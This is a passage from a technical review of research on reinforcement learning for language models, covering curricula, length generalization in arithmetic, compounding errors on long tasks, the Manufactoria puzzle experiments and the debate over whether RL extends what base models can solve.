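Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem allows a training set with very short and very long problems and nothing in between, though they conjecture that it extends to other mixtures. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse training on a range of problem lengths with small or large gaps between them. In their task, a model applies a list of L operations in order to a starting state. It already performs each operation correctly and writes down every intermediate state, but it has to learn which operation in the list comes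 next. It is rewarded only for the right final state, which it rarely reaches by luck when there are many possible states.

They prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient from problems of length L is proportional to

Δᴸ (1 − Δ)

where Δ is close to the chance of getting a step right. The first factor is tiny for long problems until the model is good at single steps. The second is tiny once it has almost stopped making mistakes.

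If Δ is 0.5, five-step problems give a signal of about 0.016, while 45-step problems give about 10⁻¹⁴. If Δ is 0.95, the signal from 15-step problems is 60% as large as the signal from five-step problems, and the signal from 45-step problems is 13% as large. (In a real run, Δ is lower on longer problems, because the model has more operations to choose from.)

This produces what Huang and colleagues call an implicit curriculum, in which the model learns the short problems before the longer ones even though training mixes them all together. If each length is only a few times the previous one, the model starts learning from the longer problems while it is still learning from the shorter ones. If the gap is too large, the model has to become almost perfect on the shorter problems first. Their signal fades before the longer problems provide any, so training slows down and the success rate on the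 longer problems stays flat for a long time before it jumps.

In an experiment that closely matched the theory, a small model learned five-step problems but made almost no progress when it trained only on problems of 15 or 45 steps. Training on all three lengths together shortened the plateaus between them. When the model trained on only five-step and 35-step problems, its success on the longer ones stayed near zero.

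Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained only on products of two five-digit numbers, scored zero for all 1,000 updates. When it trained on a mixture of three to nine digits, accuracy on each length rose soon after accuracy on the one before it. With only three, six and nine digits, the gaps caused a long delay, and accuracy on nine digits stayed at zero. The theory predicts that wide gaps cause a long but still polynomial delay, so an experiment with a fixed number of updates can't show whether the hardest problems were out of reach or would simply have taken longer.

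### Lengthening the problem or shortening the hint

A trainer can also choose the order of the problems. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves how much this can help when a solution consists of k choices, each from about d options. Parity fits if the model writes out the hidden bits one at a time and updates the parity after each. The starting model is equally likely to pick any permitted option, so its chance of finding the whole solution shrinks exponentially with k.

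They analyse two curricula. In the depth-increasing one, the model first trains on problems that stop after one choice, then on problems that stop after two, and so on. In the hint-decreasing one, the model is given most of a correct solution to finish, and less of it at each stage, which is the same idea as the backward curriculum in Montezuma's Revenge.

Leaving out logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples are

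without a curriculum: at least d²ᵏ⁺²
with either curriculum: at most (k + 1) · d²

With ten options and five choices, and constant factors also left out, that is a trillion samples without a curriculum against 600 with one. The exponents are larger than in the ten-step task because wrong choices can still earn the reward, as in parity, so the trainer has to detect a small difference in success rates. Detecting a difference of 1/d takes about d² samples. The difference is about 1/d at every stage of a curriculum, but without a curriculum it is about 1/dᵏ⁺¹ for the first choice, which takes about the square of dᵏ⁺¹ samples to detect.

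These results rest on different assumptions from those of Ran-Milo and colleagues. Training changes a single matrix, and the operations are built in. The learner also takes one gradient step per stage, so without a curriculum it gets only one update. The lower bound therefore applies to one simple method of direct training, and Bu and colleagues note that methods designed to exploit the structure of parity can do much better.

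Both curricula also require the trainer to know more than the final answer. The depth-increasing curriculum needs the correct result of every shortened problem, and the hint-decreasing one needs the beginning of a correct solution. Ran-Milo and colleagues object that this amounts to feedback for partial progress. Their own setting leaves the long problems whole but requires short ones in the training data.

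Bu and colleagues prove a similar reduction for a model whose weights stay fixed. A search procedure that uses the rewards to identify the correct route needs at least about d²ᵏ reward checks when it can test only complete answers, and at most about (k + 1) · d² when it can also test the shortened problems. Much of the benefit therefore comes from checking one choice at a time, whether or not the model is training.

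In all three theories, the easier problems use the same operations as the hard ones and are often parts of them. Outside such constructed tasks, an easier problem may have a different kind of solution. Researchers have found that training on easy problems can fail to help with hard mathematics, and that a curriculum may work only if its structure matches the target (both discussed below).

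## Arithmetic and other tasks on longer inputs than were trained

A model that has found the right strategy may still fail to run it on longer inputs. Ran-Milo and colleagues' one-layer transformer could follow much longer routes than it had trained on, but on star graphs even the best models managed only a few extra steps. Addition is a harder test of length generalization (success on problems longer than any in training) than chain-tracing, because a longer sum has both more steps and a longer input. A patient person who can add two 10-digit numbers on paper can add two 100-digit numbers the same way, but transformers often fail on sums longer than those they trained on.

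### What a 100-digit sum requires

A transformer that reads a sum such as 381+619= one character at a time, and writes the answer from left to right, has to find the right digits to add. In a sum of two n-digit numbers, the first digit of the first number is 2n + 1 characters before the equals sign, and the first digit of the second is n characters before it. These distances are 33 and 16 characters for 16-digit numbers, but 201 and 100 for 100-digit numbers. If the model has learned a separate distance for each length up to 16, it has no learned distance to use for a length of 100.

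It also has to handle carries. The sum 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000, so the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs. One shortcut is to compute each digit by looking only three columns to its right and assuming that no carry arrives from further away. This usually works, because a carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, and just 10% of random columns do. The shortcut correctly solves about 99.7% of random 10-digit sums and about 96% of random 100-digit sums, but it fails on 4,445 + 5,555. Training on random sums therefore does little to push a model toward a better method.

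Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers from scratch on ordinary addition. The models did no better than chance on sums at least five tokens longer than those in training. The researchers then put matching letters before digits in the same column, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7 and the model could find digits by letter instead of by distance. They also reversed the answer, so that the model wrote the last digit first, as people do on paper, and could work out each carry from the digit it had just written.

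With both the letters and reversed answers, most models that had trained on sums of more than 40 digits made no mistakes on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With the letters alone, models could handle longer random sums but not carries longer than those in training, which is how a model with a carry shortcut would behave. Models that wrote their answers in the usual order also learned to handle long carries when Zhou and colleagues made carries of every length equally common in the training data.

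### The short-program conjecture

To explain which tasks generalize, Zhou and colleagues use RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. Its programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The programs can compare two positions in the input or move to a neighbouring one, but can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

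The conjecture is that a transformer which has fully learned its training problems will probably generalize to longer ones under three conditions:

- A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can perform it too.
- The training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

Counting meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5, and a short program can do this by adding 1 to the last number until it reaches 5. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 150. But when all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize at all.

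The conjecture also predicts when written steps help. Parity has no short program because the model would have to loop through the bits. Writing down the running parity makes each step simple. Every model trained in this format on up to 40 bits, with letters as position labels, was perfect on 50 bits. But for finding the most common symbol in a list, written steps made both learning and generalization worse, because producing them required a longer program than finding the answer directly.

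The conjecture links finding a strategy and running it more closely than the earlier sections might suggest. Tasks with short programs also took less training, so the strategies that are easiest to find tend to work on longer inputs. A perfect score at the training lengths doesn't show that the model has found the general strategy, because it may have found a shortcut that gives the same answers at those lengths.

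Zhou and colleagues can't predict how far a model will generalize, and they admit that finding the shortest program for a task may be infeasible. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short program isn't necessarily easy to learn, because a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations together.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) later made the idea more precise using a related language, C-RASP. It proves that, under an idealized model of learning, transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have C-RASP programs. Experiments mostly support this. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) describes a set of test problems on which models generalized exactly when a C-RASP program existed. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained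 on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate up to 500 on tasks with such programs and got steadily worse on the others.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) explains, though, that the guarantee applies in the limit, as training inputs get longer. It doesn't ensure that training on 16 digits is enough for 100. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) finds that longer training examples can be exponentially more efficient than additional ones.

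These results concern standard transformers. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained a different kind of network on step-by-step traces of arithmetic on numbers with at most five digits. In several runs, the network then added 5,000-digit numbers and multiplied 1,000-digit numbers, although success varied with the training schedule.

### From 16 digits to 100 without new answers

A transformer trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits may fail on 100-digit numbers but still be able to add 17-digit ones. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used this in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* to build a curriculum in which the model writes its own answers. They trained a 14-million-parameter transformer on 2 million correct sums of numbers with 1 to 16 digits, writing the digits of every number in reverse order. The model then answered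 50,000 sums with numbers one digit longer, and they trained it on those answers as if they were correct. After they repeated this for one extra digit at a time, the model was nearly perfect on 100-digit sums, although they had given it correct answers only for numbers of up to 16 digits.

The method fails if too many of the model's answers are wrong. Errors on 17-digit sums make the 18-digit answers worse, and those make the next round worse. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. It happened within ten rounds when the model wrote its sums in the usual order. Wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a model that started with sums of 1 to 10 digits was more than 98% accurate up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

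Multiplication needed extra filtering. A model that had learned products of up to five digits by five, with written steps, scored only 13.7% on six by six after seven unfiltered rounds. Lee and colleagues then trained five copies from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed on it. For products of five digits by six, the copies averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers kept were correct. Combining the vote with the length filter gave near-perfect accuracy up to nine by nine after 31 rounds. Voting also increased the length of the maze paths a model could find from 9 steps to 30.

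Self-training works only if a model can already solve some problems slightly beyond its training range. Without written steps, models doing multiplication didn't meet this condition. Someone also has to know which problems are slightly harder, which is easy when difficulty depends on the number of digits, but not for most real work.

### Borrowing length from another task

A model can also learn to add longer numbers by training on longer examples of a related task. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on reversed addition of up to 16 digits. With addition alone, the model didn't generalize beyond 16 digits. When it also trained on subtraction of up to 32 digits, its best runs could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. The same happened when the second task split addition into its parts, adding each column without carrying and marking where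 the carries occur. Accuracy remained low beyond 32 digits, the longest length in the second task.

To check whether long inputs alone were enough, Cai and colleagues replaced the helper task with one in the same format that only required copying the first number. Addition then failed to generalize. In successful runs, addition and subtraction also came to share more attention heads, although this is a correlation. These results suggest that the model reuses part of a procedure it has learned on longer inputs.

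The effect was unreliable. Five runs that differed only in their starting weights gave very different results, and accuracy at lengths of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training. The effect was strongest when the two tasks' training lengths were within a factor of two of each other.

Pretraining on ordinary text may also help a language model handle longer inputs on a new task, even when the text looks unrelated to that task. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned versions of SmolLM, a small language model, saved at different points in its pretraining. None could do reversed addition before fine-tuning, but later versions generalized to longer sums than earlier ones.

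### Failing with the plan in hand

In all these experiments, it's hard to tell a model that executes its strategy badly from one that never found a general strategy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed this ambiguity by giving models the whole plan. The prompt contained a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. It didn't need to plan or recall any facts, and almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time.

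They still failed quickly. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, had a less than even chance of reaching turn 15 with no mistakes. That would correspond to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, the chance would not have fallen below even until turn 69.

The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. By the product rule, a model with the same accuracy p at every step will finish a task of H steps with probability s when

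H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ, which falls to 50% at n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). That is about 69 steps at p = 99% and about 693 at p = 99.9%.

| Accuracy per step | Length finished 50% of the time | Length finished 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
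| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

An improvement of 0.9 percentage points adds 624 steps if the model starts at 99%, but less than one step if it starts at 90%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short questions can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

The formula assumes constant accuracy, but in the experiment accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the fall wasn't simply due to earlier errors carrying forward.

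To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so the length of the conversation was part of the problem. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of mistakes is another mistake.

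Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones already had the knowledge the task required. When the history contained no errors, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. But size did not remove self-conditioning, meaning that their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

Written reasoning had a much larger effect. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not have this effect. The training may have shifted the models toward correct answers instead of likely text, or removing their old reasoning from the conversation may have helped. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

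Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could sum at least 80% of the time. None of the large models they tested managed more than six words without written reasoning. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per word if it never repaired a mistake.

A running total is much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues examined published failures of AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks and classified 20–48% as resembling self-conditioning, but this depends on subjective judgments about which steps were wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) provides more controlled evidence from a different setting. Models scored 10–62% lower when the conversation already contained wrong answers, and they often repeated those answers.

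### Longer procedures in 2026

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures with every step stated in the prompt. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Among the models that usually showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28%. Some of the lost accuracy came from models that never gave a readable answer. Large numbers also made the task harder, but accuracy still fell from about 60% to 34% when every value stayed below 100.

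These averages don't fit a single error rate. If accuracy per step were constant, a model that finishes 5 steps 63% of the time would finish 95 steps only about 0.015% of the time, not 20%. The mismatch probably arises because the average mixes easy and hard cases. Models were about 35 percentage points more accurate on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, so some combinations of model and problem probably reach 95 steps while others fail almost immediately.

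The same model can also fail or succeed depending on what is in its context. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number 400 records in order and do some other small tasks. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. When Serval secretly added 10 to one of the model's earlier counts, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message also included the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps every time.

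In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to calculate MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 calls in the right order and copy four large numbers from one call to the next. On one hosting service, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct, which implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, including some development runs that the researchers had stopped.

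Success collapsed when the model no longer had access to its reasoning from earlier turns. Moving the same text into its visible replies did not help. Earlier reasoning was not needed in the running-total task, so whether to keep it seems to depend on the model and the task.

Splitting up the work can extend execution much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had many copies of a language model vote on each step of a 20-disk puzzle, and solved it in more than a million steps. *LEAD* (2026) found that most of the gain in reliability came from isolating each step rather than from shortening the context. Both methods need a task that someone can divide into small steps in advance.

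The newest models still get worse on longer tasks when the steps are harder to separate. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write programs that simulate chains of physical events in three dimensions. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short chains, though the score fell much less when the model used OpenAI's coding tool. The model also has to design the simulation, so this benchmark doesn't isolate execution as the running-total task does.

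Execution is therefore easier than discovery in the sense that reminders, voting and a cleaner context often restored it without changing the model's weights. No such aid enabled the small transformers to add long numbers when they had learned a shortcut in training. But execution can still be the bottleneck on a long task. A model with 99% accuracy per step will finish a thousand-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, even though it has the right strategy.

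## Manufactoria puzzles, from no success in 128 attempts to mastery

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it better at problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, after 450 updates of GRPO on competition mathematics, the share of unseen problems that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256.

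### How one score can rise while the other falls

Both changes can come from the same shift in probabilities. Suppose a test has only two problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

The model now solves A reliably, but it solves B only a tenth as often as before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that such declines occur mainly on problems like B, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but still has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts.

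Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model's existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones, which researchers often call sharpening. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones, though this test covered only two problems.

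Lucky guesses inflate the scores at large k but don't explain the result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing blindly would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues allowed on this test. They therefore read the solutions behind the rarest correct answers. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six hard AIME problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The pattern was also the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

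Capacity doesn't explain it either. Another model with the same design, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, beat the base model at every number of attempts, so the network could hold solutions that reinforcement learning had not found. Yue and colleagues suggest that exploration is the problem. A pretrained model's attempts stay close to what it can already write, and attempts that stray far are usually nonsense and get no reward. They left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would eventually overtake the base model.

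The best-known result on the other side is *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, particularly two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. But they note that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell what a model learned and why. To avoid this, they built a benchmark called DELTA, whose problems come in families, each generated from a template. Some of the problems are in a programming language that no model had seen.

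### Sorting robots by their tapes

Manufactoria is a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colours. A factory can change the tape only with pullers, which remove the front colour and choose the robot's path based on it, and painters, which add a colour at the back. Sun and colleagues turned the game's diagrams into a text language and wrote new puzzles for it. Players had posted solutions to the original puzzles only as images, so a model could not have memorized programs in this language.

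The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. Solving each one requires building a factory that accepts a robot if its tape contains a certain run of colours anywhere, such as BRRR (one blue, then three reds). The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion parameters), solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts.

To find BRRR, a program has to keep track of how much of the pattern it has just seen.

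| Just seen | Next colour is B | Next colour is R |
|---|---|---|
| None of the pattern | B | None of the pattern |
| B | B | BR |
| BR | B | BRR |
| BRR | B | Accept the robot |

The B column is the hard part. When a blue interrupts the pattern, the program can't reject the robot, because that blue may be the start of BRRR.

Sun and colleagues reproduce one of the untrained model's failed attempts at this puzzle. The model describes the right method, a machine that moves through stages as it matches more of the pattern. But its program rejects the robot at the first mismatch, so it would accept BRRR and reject BBRRR. At least in this example, the model had an outline of the strategy before training but lacked the steps needed to make it work.

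### Partial credit, then pass or fail

At each update, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all. The trainer ran every program on a set of test tapes.

During training, the model received a reward of 1 if its program passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. It never wrote a fully correct program, and because Sun and colleagues had switched off the KL term, its failures did not change the weights.

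They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This dense reward helped for about 100 updates, but then progress stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. One likely reason is that wrong programs can earn a lot of partial credit. A factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which the tape lacks the pattern, and the model's failed program for BRRR would also pass the tests in which the tape begins with BRRR.

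For about 450 updates after the switch back to the pass/fail reward, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then, unlike in the first pass/fail run, the success rate rose sharply and ended close to 100%, including on the 100 test puzzles.

The partial credit had therefore made little visible difference to the success rate, but it had moved the model from practically never succeeding to succeeding very rarely, which was enough for training with the pass/fail reward to work. If one program in 10,000 is correct, a trainer that checks 768 programs per update will find a correct one about once every 13 updates. GRPO pushes strongly towards a lone success in its group, as in the earlier example with sixteen attempts.

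### What happens before the jump

The model must have written some correct programs well before the jump, because failures alone would not have improved it. Sun and colleagues, however, describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy.

Simple arithmetic shows how steady reinforcement of rare successes can look like a sudden discovery. Let p be the chance that a program is correct, and suppose that training adjusts a single number, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Under the plain policy gradient, p then grows at a rate

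dp/dt ∝ p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) is the size of the gradient, and the other is how much p changes when the number that controls p changes slightly. When p is tiny, both factors are tiny. Under this rule, about 99% of the training needed to go from 0.01% to 50% takes place while p is still below 1%. A chart of the success rate would show a long flat line and then a steep rise, even though nothing special happens where the rise begins.

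A real model has billions of adjustable numbers, so this doesn't rule out a later discovery. The first successes could have come from programs that worked only for easy patterns, and the model could have found the general method afterwards. Huang and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues' result as an example of the plateaus in their theory, where a model stalls because the next problems are too much harder than those it has learned. Sorting the early successes by puzzle would help distinguish these explanations.

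Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, although unlike in classic grokking, the model had been failing on its training puzzles too. They saw similar jumps in a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on the same puzzles and in the Qwen model on a second Manufactoria family. The Qwen model's performance on that second family later collapsed when training continued.

They also tried to make the jump happen earlier. One method saved successful programs and put up to three of them back into the group when the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final accuracy. Another method showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. This also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable, and sometimes the model kept its wrong answer after the feedback.

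On the second family, where the model already succeeded occasionally, 100 warm-up updates with partial credit still made later pass/fail training faster and steadier than using pass/fail rewards from the start.

### An easier puzzle has to be the right kind

Like partial credit, a curriculum can get the model out of the flat region. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families, such as accepting tapes that start with BR, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS.

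In the first intermediate family, REGEX, a factory must accept tapes that match a template, such as one or more copies of RBR with an optional B at the end. In the second, COMPR, the factory reads blue as 1 and red as 0 and must check whether the tape is a binary number of at least some value, such as 13. After training on REGEX, the model went on to master HAS almost completely, but after training on COMPR, its success rate on HAS stayed low.

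The two families were similarly difficult, judged by the average scores of four other models. Sun and colleagues conclude that an easier problem has to resemble the target in structure, because REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, while COMPR involves comparing numbers. This is plausible and fits the theories in which short problems help because they use the same steps as long ones. But the evidence comes from a single pair of families, and they may not have been equally difficult for the model in this experiment.

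The warm-up failed on a harder family called PREPEND, which asks the factory to put colours such as BR at the front of the tape. The difficulty is that painters can only add to the back. If the tape is red and blue, one solution goes like this:

1. Paint a yellow at the back as a divider, then paint B and R after it.
2. Move the original colours from the front to the back, one at a time.
3. When the yellow reaches the front, remove it.

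The tape now begins with BR, followed by its original colours in order. A program that does only part of this leaves the tape scrambled, which may be why partial credit helped so little. The model's share of passed tests rose slightly and levelled off, and it never wrote a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues say that success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the puzzle family. Training the same model on correct PREPEND programs could test whether capacity was the obstacle.

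### Bouncing balls in rotating boxes

The HAS test puzzles were new to the model, but they came from the same template as the training puzzles. To test how far a learned skill generalizes, Sun and colleagues trained the same starting model on a different task, writing Python programs that predict where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon.

The training set had 1,000 scenes from each of six families: rotating containers, moving containers, spinning balls, balls under gravity, multiple containers, and multiple balls. The untrained model solved some of the basic scenes, so the trainers could use a pass/fail reward from the start. The success rate on the training scenes stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around update 200.

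| Test scenes | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| As hard as the training scenes | 70–85% |
| Slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Much harder | Under 10% |
| New combinations of features | 60–70% |
| Periodic motion | Near zero |

The harder scenes have faster balls and tighter containers with more sides, so there are more collisions to get right. The decline looks like an execution problem, since a small error at one bounce changes every later bounce, but that can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

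The model's results on combined skills are the most impressive. It had trained on rotating containers and on moving containers, but never on one that did both, and before training it scored near zero on such scenes. Sun and colleagues think programs are unusually easy to combine, because the model can merge the code for two effects without inventing a new idea. Results for combining skills in other kinds of problem are more mixed, as discussed below.

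In the periodic scenes, the ball shuttles back and forth along a straight line because the container turns by the right amount during each flight. In a square, for example, a quarter turn brings a parallel side into position just as the ball arrives. Sun and colleagues interpret the near-zero scores as a failure to discover a new principle. But a program that simulated every collision accurately would get these scenes right without using the fact that the motion repeats. The tests check the ball's position over several cycles, so accumulated errors could account for some of the failures. The result is good evidence that the model's programs were not fully general, but weaker evidence about its ability to find new principles.

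### The dispute in 2026

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) returned to mathematics to test the argument. They gave each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, up to 256 attempts at every training problem. For each model, they then picked 20 problems near the limit of its ability. The model had first solved ten of these after slightly more than 32 attempts and had not solved the other ten at all. They trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those 20 problems, then used ordinary GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. Each model went through three such rounds.

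The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The base models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. Some of these changes are presumably luck, since a model that rarely solves a problem can fail in one set of 256 attempts and succeed in the next.

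This shows that training which includes reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a fixed budget. It doesn't show that reward alone can, because the curriculum also supplied worked solutions. Sun and colleagues' experiment better isolates the effect of reward, because the only correct HAS programs their model saw were ones it had written itself.

The starting scores in the curriculum study are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, in one attempt. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76% on the same benchmark for the base version of that model. A different prompt, answer format or length limit could explain the gap. If so, the model may have failed some of the 226 problems because of the test setup rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

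Answer format can account for much of a measured gain. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, graded a small Qwen model twice, once requiring the answer format that training rewarded and once accepting any format. Brief reinforcement learning raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within sampling error. After 2,000 further updates, the lenient score reached about 41%, so longer training also improved the model's mathematics.

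Du and colleagues then looked at individual problems, using another small model. They found 29 school word problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of attempts were correct. Sharpening clearly describes the improvement on these problems. But a model that already succeeds on nearly a quarter of its attempts has nothing left to discover, so the result is little evidence about a case like HAS.

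On 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found the pattern that Yue and colleagues had described. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-attempt score, from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the model scored about the same before training (61.6%) and after (61.4%).

They then tested which of the trained model's choices mattered. They let the base model write each solution, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, which was about 4% of the time. This hybrid kept around 90% of the single-attempt gain. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be chance. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the single-attempt gain.

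So training can teach a model to make better choices without making it lose rare solutions. Zhang and colleagues add that the hybrid doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model lacked, and that no finite number of attempts can reveal everything a model can write.

### How much zero in 128 can prove

A model that fails 128 times may still have some chance of succeeding. Assuming a constant success rate, the table gives the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and in the 76,800 programs that Sun and colleagues' setup generates over 100 updates.

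| True success rate | At least one success in 128 | At least one success in 76,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 12% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 99.95% |
| 0.001% | 0.13% | 54% |
| 0.0001% | 0.013% | 7% |

After 128 failures on a single puzzle, the model's success rate on it could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, and those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. The training run with the pass/fail reward never began to improve, which suggests that the true rate was lower still.

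The model's true success rate was probably above zero, though, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, including a correct program. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that any success rate above zero brings pass@k to 100% if k is large enough. Yue and colleagues accept this, and argue for judging the base model by whether it succeeds within a realistic number of attempts. Without that limit, even the random guesser in the ten-step task would count as having the strategy, since it succeeds about once in a million attempts.

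With a realistic limit, most of the disagreement goes away. On the mathematics benchmarks, base models reached most of the solutions within a few hundred attempts, so outcome reward had plenty of successes to reinforce. On HAS it had practically none until partial credit produced a few. A success in the base model's samples can show that training didn't create the ability, provided the reasoning is sound and not a lucky guess, but a run of failures can only put an upper limit on the success rate. Partial credit may have produced a kind of program the model would never have written, or raised the chance of one from, say, one in ten million to one in twenty thousand. In both cases, pass@128 would be zero before training, and pass/fail training would fail because it had practically no successes to reinforce.

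## Hard mathematics problems and partial solutions

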